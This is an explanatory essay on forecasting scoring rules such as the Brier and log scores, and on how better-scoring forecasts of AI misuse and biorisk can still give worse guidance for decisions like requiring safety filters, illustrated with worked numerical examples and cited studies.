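# When better-scoring forecasts lead to worse decisions about AI risk

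## What does a forecasting score measure, and what does a decision need?

Judgmental forecasting means using informed judgement to assign numerical probabilities to future events. Organisers of forecasting tournaments collect these probabilities from many people on many events, then rank the forecasters by how close they came to the outcomes. That ranking is the usual reason for trusting one forecaster over another. It measures accuracy, but someone who consults a forecaster before a decision wants to choose better than she would alone.

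Meteorologists have long distinguished a forecast's quality from its value. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) defined quality as the match between a forecast and what happened, and value as the benefit decision makers get from using it. The World Meteorological Organization's guide, *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, gives an example of a forecast with quality but little value: clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. A forecast's decision value is how much better the outcomes are, on average, for someone who acts on it than for someone who acts without it.

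Suppose a developer has finished an AI model, and a government agency must decide whether to require a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks before the model can be released. The agency asks some forecasters, "If the developer releases the model without the filter, will anyone use it within twelve months in a cyberattack that does more than $100 million of damage?"

### Scoring the forecasters

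A forecasting question must be worded precisely enough that strangers will agree on the answer. Its writer specifies the event, the deadline and the source that will settle it, here perhaps a report by the national cybersecurity agency. Forecasters enter probabilities while the question is open and may revise them. When the answer is known, the organisers resolve the question as Yes or No and compute the scores. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the forecasting site weights each probability by how long it stood. The agency's question applies only if the agency does not require the filter. If the agency does require it, organisers normally void the question without scoring anyone.

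Write p for the forecast probability and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. The two commonest scores are

Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

and for both of them lower is better. Suppose a forecaster said 30% and the attack happened. Her Brier score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, and her log score is −ln 0.3 = 1.20. Conventions differ between publications. Metaculus drops the minus sign from the log score, so that higher is better there, and Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, double the Brier score, so that it runs from 0 to 2. In the undoubled version a forecast of 50% earns 0.25 whatever happens.

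Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. If she believes the probability is q and reports p, she expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Her report affects only the first term, and that term is smallest, at zero, when p = q.

Some natural-looking rules fail this test. Metaculus considers a rule under which a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to the correct answer, and applies it to the question of whether a fair die will land on six. The honest forecast of about 17% scores 0.72 on average, but a forecast of 5% scores 0.80, so forecasters can raise their average score by exaggerating.

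The Brier and log scores differ most in how they penalise near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. Suppose two forecasters gave the attack 1% and 0.1%, and it happened. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecast of exactly zero would have received an infinite penalty. This happens in practice. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, compared four agencies' forecasts of solar flares and found that the Korean Space Weather Agency had an infinite mean log score, although its mean Brier score was better than one competitor's. They quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who rejected the log score because it makes assigning zero probability to something extremely improbable "an unforgivable sin". That severity may be the log score's main attraction for someone who worries about rare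 catastrophes, so choosing a score involves judging which errors matter.

Accuracy has two components, calibration and discrimination, which a single score does not show separately. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events occur. For example, about one in five of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 20% will happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that occur than to events that do not. Dimitriadis and colleagues express the mean score as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. The uncertainty term depends only on how often the event happens, so it is the same for every forecaster who answers the same questions.

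Suppose that developers release ten models without a filter, and that two of the ten lead to attacks. Three forecasters gave probabilities beforehand:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% for all ten models | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 50% for four models, among them the two that led to attacks; 0% for the other six | 0 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
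| Cleo | 70% for the same four models; 10% for the other six | 0.022 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.122 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but she cannot tell the agency which models need a filter. Cleo overstates the risk of every model, yet she separates the dangerous ones from the rest as well as Ben does. An agency that noticed the pattern could correct for it.

Ten questions are too few to judge a forecaster, because someone who gives an event a 90% chance may have the odds right even if it doesn't happen. The Good Judgment Project, the research programme behind the term "superforecaster" (a generalist selected for high accuracy in tournaments), ranked people after seasons of about nine months and over 100 questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein advise organisers with enough money to do the same, starting with thousands of forecasters and keeping the top 2%.

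Averages over different questions are hard to compare, because some questions are easy. Someone who gives a 2% chance to each of a series of unlikely events will get a Brier score of 0.0004 for every one that doesn't happen. Organisers therefore also report relative scores. Some compare a forecaster with a fixed baseline. The Metaculus Baseline score uses 50% for yes-or-no questions, and weather forecasters use the long-run frequency of the event or a forecast of no change. Others compare her with other people on the same question. The Metaculus Peer score is the average gap between her log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a version for the Brier score, which subtracts the group's mean on each question and divides by the group's standard deviation.

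Scoring forecasters against a 50% baseline does little to correct for easy questions, since anyone who confidently predicts that an obvious non-event won't happen beats the baseline. Comparing forecasters with their peers corrects for easy questions better, because everybody scores about the same on an obvious question and nobody gains much.

### From a probability to an action

None of these scores refers to anything that the agency might do. To bring the decision in, let C be the cost of the filter (delay, expense, honest customers whom it turns away) and L the loss from an attack, and assume for now that the filter would certainly prevent the attack. Requiring the filter costs C whatever happens. Leaving it out costs L with probability p, or pL on average. The agency should therefore require the filter when pL exceeds C, which is to say when

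p > C/L.

With C = 1 and L = 5, the decision threshold is 1/5, or 20%. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace this way of counting costs to a 1922 paper by Angstrom and note that the rule is optimal if the forecasts are calibrated. An agency that acts on a stated probability without checking calibration takes the forecast "at face value", as *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) puts it. That would be unwise with Cleo's forecasts when the threshold is low. She gave 10% to six models, none of which led to an attack, and an agency with a 5% threshold would put filters on all six.

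If a forecaster revises her estimate from 21% to 19%, the agency drops the filter, but her Brier score hardly changes. It improves by 0.008 if there is no attack and worsens by 0.032 if there is one. If another forecaster goes from 15% to 2%, the agency's decision stays the same, but his score changes several times as much, improving by 0.022 if there is no attack and worsening by 0.238 if there is one.

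A forecast on the wrong side of the 20% threshold does little harm when the true probability is close to 20%. If the true probability is 21% and the agency leaves the filter out, its expected loss is 1.05, compared with a cost of 1 for the filter, so the mistake adds only 0.05. The harm is greater when the true probability is far from the threshold and the forecast falls on the other side. If the agency acts on a forecast of 15% when the true probability is 60%, it loses an extra 2 units on average. The Brier score would also penalise such forecasts heavily over many questions, which is a large part of why accuracy and usefulness so often go together.

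Most real safeguards lower a risk without removing it, so the rule needs the probability of harm both with and without the safeguard. The agency should act when the safeguard lowers that probability by more than C/L. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts of this form. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters were asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert forecast was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% on the assumption that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against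 jailbreaking (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

A government that took those medians at face value should, in that scenario, accept the two measures together at any cost up to 0.85% of the loss from such an epidemic. That threshold is far below 20%, in a range where differences between forecasters barely change the Brier score. Since the measures will either be in force in 2028 or not, at most one of the two forecasts can be scored.

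### Four gaps between the score and the decision

A good score can fail to help the agency because of the threshold, the mix of questions, the weight each question gets, or the difference between what organisers can score and what matters.

The Brier score is closely connected to decisions. Flores and colleagues restate an old result that, up to a constant factor, it equals the average loss from acting on the forecasts, with every threshold from 0 to 1 weighted equally. The log score averages the same losses but gives more weight to extreme thresholds, so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as a threshold of 50%. But the agency has a single threshold, at 20%, so skill in telling 60% from 80% improves a forecaster's score but never changes what the agency does. Foster and Hart (2026) point out in *Proper Calibeating* that every decision problem generates its own proper scoring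 rule, which is the loss from taking the action that looks best given the forecast. A ranking by that rule can differ from a ranking by the Brier score, so even on identical questions, the forecaster with the better average Brier score may have the lower decision value, which is called a ranking reversal.

The mix of questions matters because an average score reflects whatever the organisers asked about most. The WMO guide warns that pooling many forecasts can bias the results toward the most common conditions, such as days with no severe weather. A tournament might have 95 questions about AI models' product launches and test results, and five about serious misuse. A forecaster who beats her rival by 0.01 on each of the 95 gains 0.95 points on him. If she does worse by 0.15 on each of the other five, she loses 0.75 and still finishes ahead. The agency cares about misuse, so it should have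 listened to the rival, provided that his lead on only five questions was more than luck.

Equal weights are a problem even when every question is on the right subject. In a plain average, a question about an attack that does $100 million of damage counts as much as a question about one that shuts down a country's hospitals. Metaculus does give some tournament questions a weight other than 1, but typically to avoid double counting questions that overlap heavily, not to reflect the stakes. An organiser could instead give each question an importance weight, which makes it count for more or less in the total, if she could do so without giving forecasters a reason to misreport.

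The remaining gap is between the questions forecasters are scored on and the questions a decision depends on. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes it as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions about threats to humanity's survival may take decades to resolve, and the relevance of faster-resolving questions to those threats is debatable. The 22 generalists in the epidemic study were invited for their strong results in geopolitical tournaments, but those results cannot show whether skill at geopolitics carries over to engineered viruses.

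One remedy is to score people on an indicator question, a nearer-term question whose answer should change one's view of the target question the decision depends on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports one such attempt. The indicator was a randomised trial, run by Active Site, of how much access to large language models improves people's laboratory skills. The forecasters judged that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The trial's result could be used to check their forecasts of laboratory skill but not this judgement about outbreaks, so a forecaster could predict the result exactly and still be badly wrong about how much it should change the estimated risk.

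## Can the more accurate forecaster on the same questions be the worse guide?

A forecaster can answer exactly the same questions as a rival, earn the better Brier score and still leave the person who relies on her worse off. Take again the agency for which a filter costs 1 and an attack costs 5, so that its threshold is 20%. Suppose it must decide about 100 models, and that an attack through any of them would do the same damage. Twenty of the models are risky. Each has a 30% chance of leading to an attack if the developer releases it without a filter, and six of them would do so. The other eighty have a 5% chance each, and four of them would lead to an attack. Forecasters A and B give probabilities for all 100:

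| | 20 risky models | 80 safer models | Mean Brier score | Agency's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance | 30% | 5% | 0.080 | 40 |
| Forecaster A | 18% | 5% | 0.083 | 50 |
| Forecaster B | 30% | 18% | 0.094 | 40 |

All of A's forecasts are below 20%, so an agency that follows A never requires a filter and loses 50 to the ten attacks. B greatly overstates the risk of the eighty safer models, but its 18% forecast for them is still below the threshold. An agency that follows B spends 20 on filters for the risky models and loses another 20 to the four attacks it doesn't prevent. It could not have done better even if it had known every true chance. A's forecasts have no decision value here, because an agency that knew only that one model in ten leads to an attack would also have required no filters and lost 50.

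A has the better Brier score because B is wrong about more models. A is 12 points too low on twenty of them, which adds 20 × 0.12² = 0.29 to A's expected total. B is 13 points too high on eighty, which adds 80 × 0.13² = 1.35. A also has the better log score, by 0.29 to 0.34. But only A's errors put forecasts on the wrong side of the 20% line.

A and B sort the models into the same two groups, so they are equally good at discrimination and differ only in calibration. An agency that checked A's record might notice that attacks followed 30% of the time when A said 18%, and start requiring filters at 18%. The agency would need a long record to be sure, because even if the true rate were 18%, six or more attacks among twenty models would happen about 14% of the time.

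### A score adds up many decisions

In every decision problem, the loss from acting on a forecast is a proper scoring rule. It is proper because a forecaster who misreports can only push the user towards an action that the forecaster expects to be no better. For the agency, a needless filter adds a loss of 1 and a missed attack adds a loss of 4 (the damage of 5, less the 1 that a filter would have cost). This rule is coarse, since forecasts of 21% and 90% always earn the same score.

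The link also runs the other way: every proper scoring rule corresponds to some decision problem. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, give the correspondence for yes-or-no events. Write θ for a user's threshold, C/L, and measure losses in units of L. Compared with someone who knew the outcome in advance, a user who acts on the forecast p loses

θ, if p > θ and the event does not happen (a needless precaution)

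1 − θ, if p ≤ θ and the event happens (a missed one)

and nothing otherwise. Apart from some technical conditions, every proper score for such events is a weighted sum of these losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and proper scores differ only in the weights. The Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 2. If the event does not happen, the users who took a needless precaution are those with thresholds below p, and their losses add up to

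2 ∫₀ᵖ θ dθ = p².

If the event happens, the users who missed it are those with thresholds of p or more, and their losses add up to

2 ∫ₚ¹ (1 − θ) dθ = (1 − p)².

These are the two values of the Brier score. So ranking forecasters by Brier score amounts to asking who would best serve a crowd of users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Here is how four members of that crowd would fare with A and B on the same 100 models, if an attack costs each of them 5:

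| User's threshold | Cost of a filter | Loss from following A | Loss from following B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.15 | 15 | 15 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 30 | 50 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 50 | 40 |
| 40% | 2.00 | 50 | 50 |

A is the better guide for thresholds between 5% and 18%, and B for thresholds between 18% and 30%. At any other threshold, following either forecaster leads to the same actions. A's advantage covers a slightly wider range and is larger within it, so A does better on average. An organiser who doesn't know who will use the forecasts is therefore right to rank A first, but that ranking is wrong for the agency, which knows its threshold is 20%. Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting the average loss against the threshold, in what they call a Murphy diagram, so that each user can read off the result at her own threshold.

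### Small probabilities

Equal weights are hardest to defend when the decision is about a catastrophe. An error adds its square to the expected Brier score, so a forecaster who says 0.1% when the true probability is 4% adds 0.039², or about 0.0015, to her expected score. Saying 53.9% when the true probability is 50% would add the same amount.

A government that could spend 1 on a precaution against a loss of 100 has a threshold of 1%. If it believes the forecast of 0.1%, it takes no precaution, and its expected loss is 4 instead of 1. The forecast of 53.9% would mislead only someone whose threshold lies between 50% and 53.9%. The Brier score treats the two errors alike because each misleads users across a band of thresholds 3.9 points wide. For precautions against mass casualties, though, every plausible threshold may lie in the lower band. The two measures against engineered epidemics in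 the previous section had a threshold of 0.85%.

The log score does distinguish these errors. Its average penalty is 0.109 for the forecast of 0.1% and 0.003 for the forecast of 53.9%, about 36 times less. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) object to how both scores weight decision thresholds. They call the Brier score's equal weights uninformative. They also object that the log score's weights grow without limit as the threshold approaches 0 or 1, where one kind of mistake does almost no harm and the user can follow a fixed policy without consulting a forecast.

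This objection is fair for many everyday decisions but weaker for rare catastrophes. Whether a fixed policy is good enough depends on how the user's threshold compares with the probabilities she faces. A user with a 1% threshold needs no forecaster if every risk is above 10%, but she needs a good one if some are 0.1% and others 4%. Organisers can also build proper scores that give more weight to chosen thresholds, as a later section discusses.

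### Calibrated forecasters can be in the wrong order too

A and B differ only in calibration, which raises the question of whether reversals can also occur between well-calibrated forecasters. Foster and Hart show that someone who acts on calibrated forecasts has no regret. If she looks back over all the occasions when the forecaster gave a particular probability, she finds no other single action that would have served her better on those occasions. This guarantee holds for every decision with bounded gains and losses. A's forecasts fail the no-regret test at the agency's threshold, because filters on the twenty models that A put at 18% would have saved the agency 10.

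But calibration does not guarantee that a forecaster draws the distinctions a user needs. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated series of forecasts in which one does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse on the spherical score, another proper rule. The same thing can happen with the agency's costs. Suppose Dana and Eli forecast attacks for eighty models:

| Models | Attacks | Dana | Eli |
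|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 5% | 15% |
| 20 | 5 | 25% | 15% |
| 20 | 8 | 60% | 40% |
| 20 | 16 | 60% | 80% |

Both are perfectly calibrated. For example, 24 of the 40 models that Dana gave a 60% risk led to attacks. Eli has the better Brier score, 0.164 against 0.179, because he can tell a 40% risk from an 80% risk. That doesn't help the agency, which requires a filter in both cases. The agency does need to tell a 5% risk from a 25% risk, and only Dana can do that. If it follows Dana, it pays for 60 filters and suffers one attack, for a total loss of 65, compared with 40 filters, six attacks and a loss of 70 if it follows Eli.

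No correction to Eli's probabilities would fix this, because he gives the same forecast for models that the agency should treat differently.

### When no reversal is possible

Ehm and colleagues say that one forecaster dominates another when she does at least as well at every threshold. She then does at least as well on every proper score, because each is a weighted sum of the same threshold losses, with no negative weights. Everyone who acts on the probabilities also does at least as well with her forecasts, even when choosing among more than two options. Checking for dominance on a set of resolved questions requires comparing average losses at only a finite number of thresholds, because the graph of losses can jump or bend only at probabilities that one of the forecasters stated.

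A forecaster is sure to dominate her rival, on average over the possible outcomes, if her probability on every question lies between the rival's and the true chance. If the true chance is 30%, for example, a forecast of 25% is at least as good as 15% for every decision-maker. When the two forecasts are on opposite sides of the true chance, the closer one can be the worse guide. Suppose the true chance is 22% and an agency acts when the forecast is above 20%. The agency does slightly better with a forecast of 40% than with one of 18%, because acting is the better choice at 22% and only the 40% forecast leads it to act.

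Extra information can also produce dominance. Ehm and colleagues cite a proof by Holzmann and Eulert about ideal forecasters, who always state the exact probability that their information implies. If one ideal forecaster knows everything another knows and something more, she dominates. Tsyplakov later showed that the less informed forecaster need not be ideal. Whatever mistakes he makes, he does no better than she does at any threshold.

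The strongest defence of general scores applies when the top forecaster knows more than the others and uses that knowledge well. Her better Brier score then comes with forecasts that serve every user at least as well as the others' do, so nobody has to work out who the users are or when they would act. This helps because tournament organisers seldom know who will use the forecasts, and officials may be unable or unwilling to say what probability would make them act.

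Real forecasters rarely meet the conditions exactly, as Ehm and colleagues acknowledge. One person may follow AI developers' safety tests closely while another understands how criminal hackers make money. Neither knows everything the other knows, so each may be the better guide at some thresholds.

### How often do rankings change?

Reversals can happen, but how often they do is a separate question. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (Hu and Kash, 2025) describes a 2013 study in which Merkle and Steyvers ranked forecasters by a broad family of proper scores. Some of the scores gave very similar rankings, and others gave clearly different ones. Two recent studies also compare rankings by score with the results of decisions.

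Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared weather forecasts over Europe from two models, the physics-based model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs and a machine-learning model called ArchesWeatherGen. Each model produced sets of 50 forecasts for 2021, up to 15 days ahead. They scored these with the usual measures, including a proper score for forecasts of quantities such as temperature. Then they simulated users who always choose the action with the lowest expected cost, and added up what those users would have paid.

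In one task, farmers decide whether to protect crops from frost. The two models had similar temperature scores, especially 15 days ahead. Yet at that range, farmers whose crops die only in severe cold paid up to 15% less with the machine-learning model, while farmers with more delicate crops paid up to 11% more. In a task about protecting people from heat, the machine-learning model cut costs by up to 9% 10 days ahead for the highest danger thresholds. The models hardly differed in a third task, in which wind farm operators promise in advance how much power they will deliver. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that this is because these promises depend on the whole range of wind speeds, so the costs depend on much the same skill that the general score measures.

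The study's title overstates these results. The models were nearly tied on accuracy, and the choice between them depended on the crop, so the frost result doesn't show that a clearly more accurate model was the worse guide. The percentages are the largest differences across many combinations of temperatures and costs, and the researchers had to invent the cost functions because they could find no published ones. They also checked each model against a different record of the actual weather, which may explain part of such small differences.

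Schneider and colleagues trained ten machine-learning models on each of five datasets, including records of heart disease and of a bank's marketing calls. They repeated this 100 times, splitting the data differently each time. They ranked the models by each score and by how well a user would have done by acting on the predictions. For yes-or-no decisions, they drew the users' thresholds from a distribution that peaks at 10% and has a median of about 15%.

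They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For the Brier score, the median τ ranged from 0.45 on the heart disease data to 0.72 on the bank data. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.72 means that the score puts about one pair of models in seven in the wrong order for the user, and a τ of 0.45 means rather more than one pair in four. The log score did about as well. A common measure of calibration alone did worse than the Brier score on all five datasets, so someone choosing between models without knowing the threshold is better off using the Brier score than calibration.

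Schneider and colleagues also built a score that weights thresholds by the same distribution from which they drew the users. This gave it an advantage in the test, and its median τ was higher on every dataset, between 0.58 and 0.80. Even so, about 10% to 20% of pairs were still in the wrong order. A score that covers a range of thresholds, even a sensible range, can give the wrong order for a user with one particular threshold.

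General scores did much worse when the user could pick only a few cases, typically the top 1%. An agency would face a similar choice if it had enough staff to inspect only the most dangerous AI models. The Brier score's median τ was 0.63 on the bank data but slightly negative on the other four datasets. Part of the reason may be that the task was too easy. Schneider and colleagues suggest that on many datasets all the models may have picked only correct cases, which would leave little difference in their usefulness to measure. Even the score designed for this task had a τ close to zero on two datasets.

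Schneider and colleagues then tried a case with real prices, with a wind farm bidding in the Belgian electricity market in December 2024. The median τ was −0.16 for the log score and 0.16 for the new scores. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile included zero for every score, so one month of bidding was not enough to show that any of them could identify the more profitable models, although Schneider and colleagues present the result as a success for their scores.

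### What carries over to forecasts about AI

The mathematics applies to any probability forecast, whether it comes from a weather model or a person. But the frequencies of reversal in these studies can't be applied to people forecasting AI risk, because neither study included human forecasters or questions about AI. Human forecasters may also differ from one another more than ten models trained on the same data do. Reversals could be rarer than in these studies if the forecasters differ mostly in general skill, and more common if they differ mostly in what they know about.

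Weather researchers can also test a decision on every day of the year at many places, whereas a tournament on AI might have a hundred questions, only a few of them near anyone's threshold. In the example at the start of this section, B's advantage depends on what happens with twenty risky models. If each has a true 30% chance of leading to an attack, there is about a one in four chance that four or fewer will, and then the agency would have done at least as well by following A. An agency that picked its forecaster by past results at its own threshold would therefore sometimes pick the wrong one through bad luck.

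The simulated users in both studies also act automatically on a number, whereas an official can ask A why the risk is 18%, find the reasoning too optimistic and require the filter anyway. A farmer knows roughly what a crop is worth, but an agency can only guess how much damage an unprecedented cyberattack would do, or how many attacks a filter would stop. This makes the agency's threshold uncertain too, which strengthens the case for a general score. If the agency knew only that its threshold was between 5% and 30%, with every value equally likely, it should follow A.

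## How do easy and unimportant questions decide who ranks first?

Every question in the examples so far affected a decision. Most tournament questions don't affect any decision, so a forecaster can rank first by scoring slightly better than others on many of them.

Suppose a tournament asks 100 questions about AI, and two new forecasters, again called A and B, answer all of them. Ninety-five are routine questions, such as whether a company will release a product by June, and none of those events happens. Each of the other five asks whether criminals will use a particular AI model to attack the country's hospitals, and three of the attacks happen. For each of the five, the agency can spend 1 on backup systems that would prevent a loss of 5, so its threshold is again 20%. The backup systems don't affect whether criminals attack, so the organisers can score these questions whatever the agency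 does.

| | 95 routine questions (none happens) | 5 decisive questions (3 happen) | Mean Brier score | Mean log score | Agency's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 1% | 1% | 0.0295 | 0.148 | 15 |
| Forecaster B | 15% | 60% | 0.0334 | 0.188 | 5 |

A wins on both scores. But an agency that follows A buys no backup systems and loses 15 to the three attacks, while one that follows B buys five sets, two of them needlessly, and loses 5.

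A's Brier score is better by 0.0224 on each routine question, and B's is better by an average of 0.348 on the decisive ones. One decisive question therefore offsets between 15 and 16 routine ones. B ranks first with 77 routine questions and A ranks first with 78, even though neither forecaster's judgement of the attacks has changed. The log score penalizes A more for saying 1% before an attack, but it also penalizes B more for saying 15% on routine questions, so A needs only 69 of them to rank first.

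Five questions are enough to discredit A's forecasts of the attacks, though they would normally be too few to judge a forecaster. If each attack really had a 1% chance, independently of the others, three or more would happen about once in 100,000 tries. This is hard to see in A's average score because it combines three very bad scores with 97 nearly perfect ones.

A deserves some credit for the routine questions, which might be the important ones for another user. A question's importance depends on who is asking and what they could do about the answer. For example, a rival company might prepare for a product launch whenever the forecast probability of one is above 10%. If it relied on B's forecasts, it would prepare for 95 launches that never happened.

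### How routine questions pile up

Organisers need about 100 questions to tell forecasters apart reliably, according to *the forecasting proficiency test*, a newsletter post by a participant in the Good Judgment Project. If they want results within a year, all of those questions must resolve by then, and each needs a source that everyone will accept.

Questions about product launches and test results are easy to settle, because a company announces the launch or publishes the result. The damage from a cyberattack is much harder to establish. Victims may hide it, and investigators may need years to find out whether the attackers used an AI model. An organiser who wants to avoid disputes therefore has good reason to replace a question about damage with another about launches.

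Near-duplicate questions also take little effort to write. An organiser can take one test of AI models and ask whether any model will score above 70% by December, then ask the same about 75%, 80%, 85% and 90%. If the best model reaches only 60%, a forecaster who doubted that progress would be fast gets credit on all five questions for one correct judgement.

Even questions with quite different wording can depend on the same thing. Twenty questions about one company's next model may all turn on whether the company finishes it on time. If a forecaster's leads over a rival on n questions have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the n questions carry about as much evidence as

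n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

unrelated questions. With n = 20 and ρ = 0.5, that is 1.9. The theme counts twenty times in the average but provides about as much evidence as two separate questions would. Removing or down-weighting the overlap makes the ranking less dependent on luck, but if the remaining questions are still about launches, it brings the ranking no closer to what the agency needs. The question sets that researchers use to rank AI forecasting systems, the subject of a later section, raise the same problem.

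### Forecasters who choose their own questions

Many tournaments let people choose which questions to answer. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) describes three years of data from the Good Judgment Project, in which over 4,300 people could answer more than 300 questions. The average participant answered 55 a year, and about two-thirds of the possible forecasts were missing.

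Bo and colleagues expect people to choose questions that look easy or that fall within their own field, which makes their scores overstate their skill. Comparing people only on questions they all answered doesn't always solve this, because they may have none in common. For example, if one analyst covers carmakers and another covers telephone companies, the difference between their scores may only reflect which industry is easier to predict.

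A forecaster who wants a low average Brier score has a reason to avoid uncertain questions, even if she knows the right probability. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove this in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. If the true chance of an event is q, the best possible forecast has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q). Suppose her average so far is 0.09, which is 0.1 × 0.9. Any question with a true chance between 10% and 90% will then raise her average in expectation, even if she forecasts it perfectly. A forecast of 40% is certain to raise her average, because the best score it can get is 0.16.

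This incentive works against the agency. A forecaster who knew that the chance of an attack was exactly 20%, the point at which the agency's decision changes, would expect a score of 0.16 for saying so. If her average were 0.09, she would do better to skip the question, because she would expect answering it to worsen her average. If A had skipped the five decisive questions, A's average would have improved from 0.0295 to 0.0001.

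The choice of questions may still reveal something about skill. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) took a statistical model that estimates ability from people's forecasts and added data on which questions each person chose. They found that good forecasters tend to choose more questions than bad ones, and that these choices add information about ability beyond the forecasts themselves. They suggest that such a model could also give people a new incentive to take part.

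Other results give less reason to treat answering many questions as a sign of skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite a study of the Good Judgment Project in which people who answered more questions had slightly worse scores, though the correlation was only 0.07. They also cite research by Bennett and Steyvers in which people who more often skipped questions with no correct answer had better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.46. Recognizing what one can't predict is evidently part of forecasting well. Neither result measures whether forecasters choose the questions that matter, and credit for answering many questions could go to someone who answered all 95 routine ones and skipped the ones about attacks.

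### Scoring against a baseline or a crowd

Organisers usually adjust for difficulty with the baseline and peer scores described earlier. A peer score makes comparisons fairer when people have answered different questions. If one person forecast only close elections and another only obvious ones, it compares each with others who forecast the same elections.

When every forecaster answers every question, however, neither kind of score can change the ranking. A baseline score subtracts the same amount from A's and B's scores on each question, so A's total lead stays the same. A peer score compares each forecaster with all the others, which multiplies every lead by the same number, n/(n − 1), where n is the number of forecasters. Either way, B still scores worse than A 95 times for saying 15% where A says 1%.

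Some researchers also divide by the spread of scores on each question, so that a lead counts for more when most people's scores are close together. This can make the problem worse. If only A and B are in the tournament, every lead is then worth the same number of points, and A beats B by 97 questions to 3, because A also had the better score on the two attacks that didn't happen. In a larger crowd the result depends on how much people disagree, but a small error on a question that nearly everyone finds obvious can still count as much as a large error on one they disagree about.

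If organisers average the relative scores instead of adding them up, forecasters still have a reason to skip questions. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of a forecaster who knows for certain that an event won't happen, while the crowd gives it a 5% chance. Her forecast of 0% beats the crowd's by only 0.05², or 0.0025. They say a good forecaster beats the crowd by an average of 0.05 or more, so this correct answer would lower her average.

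Adding up the scores removes that problem, but it lets people gain by copying. Suppose half the crowd says 10% and half says 50%. Someone who enters the mean, 30%, gets a Brier score of 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, while the crowd averages 0.53 and 0.13. Her score is 0.04 better than the crowd's average either way, even if she knows nothing about the question. One of the two authors, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 in a few months under the site's points system at the time by entering the community's median forecast on many questions.

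Sempere and Lawsen suggest filling every gap in a person's record with the crowd's median forecast and averaging over all the questions. A forecaster can then no longer improve her average by skipping a question on which she could beat the crowd, and she gains nothing from copying the median. But she gets no credit for being the first to answer. A still ranks first under this rule, because neither A nor B left any gaps to fill.

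### Credit for early forecasts

Most questions get easier as the deadline approaches, so a fair comparison also has to take account of when people made their forecasts. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, illustrate the difficulty with a question that is open for two days, about an event that happens on the third. Two people say 75% and two say 25%. One of each pair answers on the first day and the other waits until the second. The table converts their scores to the 0-to-1 scale used here, and lower is better in every column:

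| Forecast | Made on | Brier score | Cultivate Labs' score | Score proposed by Schuler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Day 1 | 0.0625 | −0.25 | 0.06 |
| 75% | Day 2 | 0.0625 | −0.125 | 0.45 |
| 25% | Day 1 | 0.5625 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 25% | Day 2 | 0.5625 | 0.125 | 0.74 |

The plain Brier score, averaged over the days on which each person had a forecast, ignores timing. Cultivate Labs, the company whose software runs the public site Good Judgment Open, compares each day's score with the crowd's median and multiplies the result by the share of days on which the person had a forecast. This gives extra credit for being right early but also an extra penalty for being wrong early, so the person who said 25% on the first day ranks below the one who made the same mistake a day later with more information. Schuler and colleagues get the order they want with a proposed rule that gives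 the worst possible score for any day without a forecast and counts errors more heavily as the deadline approaches.

All three methods leave out the date of the decision. If the agency has to order its backup systems on the evening of the first day, it can't use forecasts made on the second day, however accurate they are. Giving extra weight to the final days therefore favors forecasts that come too late for an agency that decides early. Such an agency would learn more by scoring only the forecasts in place when it had to choose.

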